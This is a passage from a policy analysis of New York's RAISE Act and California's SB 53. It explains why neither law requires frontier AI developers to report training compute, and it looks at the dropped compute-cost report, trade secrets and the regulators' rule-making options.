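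New York is building some capacity to investigate. Its oversight office made its first full-time appointment, Marc Gilman, in September 2026 and planned to hire more staff over the following months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The National Law Review reported that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the oversight office review safety frameworks. The state has said it can act against companies that fail to register, but in Infobae's report a spokeswoman gave no details of how.

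Most of this oversight depends on companies coming forward. The research centre can review a framework only if a company has written one, and the office can ask for more information in a disclosure statement only if a company files one. To find a company that should have come forward but hasn't, officials would need a reason to suspect it, such as a very capable new model, an unusually large data centre or a tip from an employee. They could much more easily justify suspecting a company with billions in revenue and a famous model than a little-known laboratory with rich investors, no public product and a training run that it says used 9 × 10^25 operations.

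## Why compute decides coverage but is not itself reported

Neither California nor New York requires developers to report how much compute they use, though such reports would make it easier for officials to check which developers the laws cover. A company has to estimate its training compute to find out whether the laws apply to it, but it never has to give anyone the estimate or disclose how it divides its computing among training, research, safety work and serving customers.

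### What developers publish and file

Both laws list what each document must contain, so a reader can check each item for any mention of compute. The table is based on AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act.

| Document | Who provides it | Required contents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (published) | Large frontier developers | How the developer deals with ten matters: outside standards, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, release decisions, outside assessors, updates, security of unreleased weights, incidents, internal governance, and its own use of its models |
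| Basic model report (published) | All frontier developers | The developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions on use |
| Additions to the model report (published) | Large frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, other steps taken under the framework |
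| Incident report (filed) | All frontier developers | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use |
| Internal-use summary (filed) | Large frontier developers | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models |
| Disclosure statement (filed, New York only) | Large frontier developers | The developer's names and addresses, its major owners, three contacts |

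None of these items is an amount of compute. A company whose largest model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations would give the same kinds of information as one whose largest model took 3 × 10^27.

The safety framework requirement comes closest to making developers disclose compute. A developer must explain its thresholds for deciding whether a model might be dangerous, and it may choose to base one on compute. For example, it might promise to repeat its tests whenever a new model uses four times as much training compute as the last one it tested. It would have to describe that rule, "in detail" in New York, but readers still wouldn't learn how much compute either model used.

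The framework must also cover how the developer reviews risks before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", although compute would be a natural measure. Suppose two companies each run an unreleased model with 100 billion active parameters for their own research. One uses 10^21 operations a day, enough to produce about 5 billion tokens, and the other uses 10^24, enough for 5 trillion. The second company uses its model a thousand times as much, but neither company has to report the scale in its internal-use summary.

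Developers don't have to keep a record of their compute calculation. If they redact a published document, they must keep the full version for five years, but none of these documents has to include a compute estimate. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and give regulators the documentation on request.

### The compute-cost report in the March 2025 bill

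New York's legislators originally planned to collect a compute figure. The New York State Senate's text of the March 2025 bill would have required a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. When the developer sent the auditor's report to the attorney general, it would also have had to submit the "updated total compute cost" of training its frontier models.

The bill capped fines at 5 per cent of that figure for a first violation and 15 per cent for later ones. A developer that reported $5 billion could have owed up to $250 million the first time and $750 million after that.

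The maximum fines were percentages of the total compute cost "as reported by the large developer", which gave companies a reason to report a low total. Suppose a developer has used 400 million chip-hours to train its frontier models. If it calculates an average market price of $2 an hour, it reports $800 million and its maximum first fine is $40 million. At $1.50 an hour, it reports $600 million and the maximum is $30 million.

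The auditor might have limited this, because the audit covered compliance with the whole section of the bill containing the reporting duty. The bill also banned knowingly false statements in the required documents, but a low figure based on a defensible average price would not have been false.

The penalty rule also had a gap. If a company broke the law by never reporting a total, the court would have had no reported figure from which to calculate 5 per cent. The same problem could have arisen in a developer's first months under the act, because its first figure was due only with its first audit report. In either case, the attorney general could still have asked for a court order to make the company comply.

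The report would have shown how much compute went into frontier models, but not how the company divided all its compute among different uses. Suppose a developer uses $1 billion worth of compute in its first year: $300 million to train frontier models, $450 million for research and $250 million to serve customers. It would have reported $300 million. Moving $100 million of its research compute from making models more capable to making them safer would not have changed the reported figure.

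Even for training, the total did not show how much a company spent on each model. A company that reported $600 million might have trained one very large model or four at $150 million each. The attorney general also could not have converted the total into operations without knowing which chips the company used and their hourly price. Under the earlier assumptions, $600 million buys about 4.3 × 10^26 operations on H100s at $2 an hour and 6.5 × 10^26 on the newer chip at $3.

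### Why New York dropped it

The 3 June 2025 print of the bill removed both the report and the percentage fines, nine days before the legislature passed the bill. The New York State Senate's text of the June 2025 version also omits them, and it has no yearly audit, which is when developers would have submitted the figure.

The bill's text gives no reason for the change. The most likely explanation is that the 3 June print introduced fixed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, so calculating a fine no longer required a reported total. That would explain why both provisions were removed at the same time. The definition of a large developer still depended on compute cost, so the attorney general could have used the figure to check coverage. But it would have been of little use for that, because only companies that already accepted they were large developers would have submitted one.

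The change may also have been a concession to the largest companies. It cut the maximum fine for a first violation by $240 million for a developer with $5 billion in compute costs, but doubled it from about $5 million to about $10 million for a developer just above the $100 million threshold.

The June 2025 version contained one reference to compute that the March bill lacked. Developers had to describe in their safety protocols how they tested whether running a model "with increased computational resources" could raise the risk of critical harm. This requirement mattered most for reasoning models. The attorney general would have learned how developers tested the effect of extra compute, but not how much compute they used. The amended act has no such requirement.

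### Making existing practice compulsory

In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature said that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. It concluded that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. It didn't explain why developers don't have to report compute. New York's findings are nearly identical.

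Both laws also let a developer meet the model-report requirement with a system card or model card, which AI companies already publish with new models. The legislatures were largely requiring what companies already did voluntarily. Developers of closed models seldom published their training compute, so it was not part of that practice.

This is an inference, but it fits the texts well. It also helps explain why New York did not restore a compute report when it rewrote the RAISE Act using California's wording. Hochul wanted the two states to share a benchmark, and a separate compute report would have made their laws less alike. But New York departed from California's text in other ways, such as the disclosure statement, so wanting the laws to match can't be the whole explanation.

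The legislatures could also have required developers to report training compute. They had found voluntary reporting inadequate, and a developer that publishes nothing about its compute is an example of the inconsistency they complained about. Training compute would have been an obvious item to include if they had wanted to standardise technical disclosures as well as safety ones, because coverage already depended on it.

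### A purpose limited to catastrophic risk

Both laws are about catastrophic risk, as their sponsors said. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* cited warnings about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and society losing control of AI. Lawmakers with these concerns might reasonably want to know what a model can do and how its developer controls it, and have little interest in how many chips the company uses to answer customers' questions.

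Separately from the duties it places on frontier developers, SB 53 creates a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would support research and widen access to computing. The consortium must survey California's public, private and non-profit cloud infrastructure, but the survey would not describe how frontier developers use it. This part of the act takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

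The focus on catastrophe better explains why the laws don't require developers to break down their compute by purpose than why they don't require a total. Both laws use training compute to decide which models to cover, so they treat it as relevant to catastrophic risk. A model trained with 3 × 10^27 operations is at thirty times the threshold, and officials preparing for new dangers would presumably want to know that it existed.

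A breakdown showing the compute used for safety testing could also be relevant. Suppose a company's framework promises automated tests for dangerous capabilities before every release. It runs 50,000 test conversations on one model but only 5,000 on the next because its chips are busy with other work. The company has to summarise both assessments publicly, but it could describe them in similar language and leave out the difference in scale. The breakdown would show the reduction. The legislatures also wrote that safety would depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and the resources a company puts into safety are some evidence of care.

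Compute figures are imperfect evidence of safety work, though. A few biologists who spend weeks questioning a model by hand may learn more about its dangers than they would from a million automated conversations, and they would use almost no compute. A company that had to publish the share of its compute spent on safety might run large, uninformative tests to increase it. Officials would need to read a compute figure alongside the tests and their results.

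### Trade secrets

Compute figures can help a competitor. The formula for estimating pre-training compute also works in reverse:

training tokens ≈ training operations ÷ (6 × active parameters)

Suppose a developer discloses that it pre-trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a rival estimates from the model's speed and price that it has about 500 billion active parameters. The rival can then infer that the developer used roughly 100 trillion tokens of data. A breakdown of compute by type of training would reveal more. If it showed that the developer had tripled the share used for reinforcement learning, rivals might conclude that the model's gains came from there.

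Both laws let developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. Neither law connects trade secrecy to compute in particular, so it is only a possible reason why the legislatures did not require developers to report compute.

The sensitivity of compute figures is a better reason not to publish them than not to file them with the government. SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to send California confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and New York will require the same from 1 January 2027. Those summaries could contain information at least as sensitive as a compute total. The states must limit which officials can read them, and both laws exempt them from public-records requests. The 2023 federal order also required companies to report their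 training activities to the government. Under New York's March 2025 bill, the attorney general would have received the compute-cost figure, but nobody would have had to publish it.

Confidential filing still carries some risk, because both states may pass certain reports to other government bodies and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Developers could limit what a leak would reveal by reporting in bands, such as 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 operations and 3 × 10^26 to 10^27. In the example above, a rival that learned only the first band could narrow the amount of data only to between 33 trillion and 100 trillion tokens.

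### Burden and votes

Legislators said they wanted to limit the burden on some companies. SB 53's findings mention sparing smaller companies, and Hochul objected to broad obligations in a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine. Both bills also lost some duties before they became final, including yearly outside audits, which presumably made them easier to pass.

These statements don't show that anyone dropped compute reporting to win votes. The California finding concerns smaller companies, which a reporting duty limited to large frontier developers would not affect. Hochul wrote her memorandum six months after New York's compute-cost report was removed, so her objection can't explain the removal and at most helps explain why nobody restored the report. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King said the December agreement gave the state narrower oversight powers than the sponsors had hoped,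 which suggests that the sponsors had little room to add new filings.

Reporting total training compute would not be much of a burden, because every company near the threshold has to estimate the total to know whether it is a frontier developer. A careful company would already have the estimate in writing.

Reporting compute would take somewhat more work for a company well above the threshold. A developer that knows only that its model took between 5 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations can tell it is covered, but it would need a better estimate to file a precise figure. It would also have to decide how to count synthetic data and discarded versions, which the laws leave unclear. Reporting in bands would reduce this work too.

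### Sorting compute by purpose

Breaking down compute by purpose would be much harder than reporting a total, because many activities fit more than one category. The table divides up the $1 billion worth of compute that the developer in the earlier example uses in a year.

| Activity | Compute | Usual heading | Could it count as safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether models can help make weapons | $5 million | Safety | Yes |
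| Training models to refuse dangerous requests | $15 million | Training | Yes |
| Studying how models work internally | $60 million | Research | Partly |
| Running filters on customers' requests | $30 million | Serving customers | Yes |
| All other training, research and customer service | $890 million | Various | No |

If the developer counts only the weapons tests, its safety share is 0.5 per cent. If it counts the first four rows in full, the share is 11 per cent. Both answers are defensible because some safety work also serves other purposes. Research into how models work can help a developer find hidden dangers, but also build a more capable model. A filter that blocks requests for weapons may also block spam, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

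Neither law sets out a method for making these choices. If a state had required each company to report its safety share, the company with the broadest definition would have looked the most responsible. That is a good reason for a legislature to hesitate, although nothing in the findings suggests that either legislature considered the question.

Despite this difficulty, a state could still require some kinds of breakdown. It could let each developer choose its own categories but require it to explain them and keep them the same from year to year. The figures would be useless for ranking companies, but they could show whether one company's safety work was growing as fast as its training. Both laws already require developers to make harder judgements, such as whether a risk is catastrophic and whether a modified model has changed enough to need a new report.

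The difficulty of counting training operations also doesn't explain why the laws don't require companies to report a total. The laws can't work unless companies can count these operations. The remaining disputes about how to count them matter as much for coverage as they would for reporting, and the legislatures set a threshold anyway.

### What New York's office could add

New York could begin collecting compute figures without another vote in the legislature. Its oversight office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in the Department of Financial Services, has at least two ways to do so.

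The first is the disclosure statement. Section 1428 lists what the statement must identify, but also provides that it "shall contain all the information required by the office". The natural reading is that the office can add to the list, which at present covers only who the developer is and who owns it. A private company must name everyone who holds a stake of at least 5 per cent or held one in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company must name only owners of 50 per cent or more. The office could also ask for the number of operations the developer used to train its largest model.

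A developer must renew its statement when the information in it materially changes. If the office asked for an exact compute figure, every larger training run might require a new filing. Asking for a band would reduce the number of renewals. For instance, a developer whose largest model went from 4 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^26 operations would stay in the band from 3 × 10^26 to 10^27.

The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in its statement. A wrong compute figure left uncorrected for a year would cost the developer $365,000, less than 0.1% of the smallest revenue a large frontier developer can have. The attorney general might also be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, if a court agreed that a statement with a false figure was not a "compliant document".

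The second way is the rule-making power in section 1429. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that they would promote safety and transparency in line with the act's purpose. The section's expressly non-exhaustive list of examples covers information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and sending safety frameworks to the office.

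The office's power to "consider" requirements probably includes the power to impose them. The sentence would otherwise be almost pointless, since an office needs no permission to think about something, and the same section authorises it to adopt regulations. A developer that objected to a compute rule could more plausibly argue that all three examples concern safety incidents or safety plans, and that compute is a different kind of information. The office could answer that the act already treats training compute as an indicator of risk. It would find it harder to defend a demand for data on every use of compute, including customer service, unless it could connect each use to catastrophic risk.

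A rule under section 1429 could apply to developers in both tiers, but only large frontier developers file disclosure statements. The rule probably could not reach a company that claims to be below 10^26 operations, because the act's reporting duties apply only to frontier developers. Compute reports would therefore do little to expose a company that had wrongly decided it was not covered. They would be more useful for tracking how fast covered models are growing. Kumar and Manning examined setting the threshold relative to the largest training run, which would require that kind of information.

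The office could also ask for compute in the quarterly internal-use summaries. These are already handled confidentially and exempt from public-records requests, though the office may share them with other government bodies. The exemption mistakenly cites section 1421 for the summaries instead of section 1422, which requires developers to send them, but its meaning is clear. The act gives disclosure statements no such exemption, so a developer that put compute in its statement would have to rely on the trade-secret protection in New York's general public-records law.

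The office may also need a measure of size to divide its costs. Large frontier developers must pay these costs in "pro rata shares", but the act does not specify in proportion to what. Suppose the costs are $10 million and two developers have registered. Developer A has $30 billion in revenue and has used 2 × 10^26 operations for training, while developer B has $10 billion in revenue and has used 6 × 10^26.

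| Basis for sharing the costs | Developer A pays | Developer B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $5 million | $5 million |
| Revenue | $7.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Training compute | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |

Revenue seems the more likely basis because it is easier to verify and the upper tier already depends on it. If the office chose compute, it would have to collect compute figures.

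### The portal and its guidance

The office has started to set up its filing system. To register through the RAISE Portal, developers get access for their staff, confirm that those staff may act for the company and submit the disclosure information. According to the National Law Review, the department's guidance requires developers to file internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April.

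The National Law Review and Infobae both describe the portal's filings in much the same terms as the statute, and neither mentions a question about compute. Their summaries might omit a single line on a form, but they would probably mention a new duty to report how a company divides its compute.

Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported in September that the governor was considering extending the law to require emergency switches that could isolate or shut down an advanced model that was out of control. Such a duty could make some compute information necessary, because anyone shutting down a model has to know which data centres are running it. A company could identify those data centres without disclosing how much compute the model used.

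Assembly Member Alex Bores said in the governor's signing announcement (EIN Presswire, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*) that the RAISE Act "sets the stage for greater disclosure". Section 1429 gives that claim some legal basis, but whether the section leads to compute reporting depends on the office.

### California's narrower options

California has no equivalent power. The Department of Technology could note in its yearly review that outsiders can't verify coverage without compute figures, but its task is to recommend better definitions, not new reporting requirements.

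The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports and internal-use summaries, has slightly more freedom to ask about compute. It designs the mechanism for reporting incidents, which must include the four items SB 53 lists, and it could add an optional question about the model's training compute. It would struggle to require an answer, because its only express power to adopt regulations is to recognise federal incident-reporting rules as a substitute for California's.

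SB 53 also encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice by publishing more in their model reports than it requires. They could include their training compute. Safety frameworks became standard before the legislature required them, and compute disclosure might too if several large developers began doing it, but a company could still keep its figure secret.

California might also obtain compute figures from New York. If New York's office required compute in the internal-use summaries, it could apparently share them with a California agency, because it may pass summaries to "other governmental entities". New York exempts reports that its office passes on from public-records requests, but California's own public-records law would govern California's copy. SB 53 exempts internal-use reports filed under that act, but it is less clear whether the exemption protects a summary written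 for New York.
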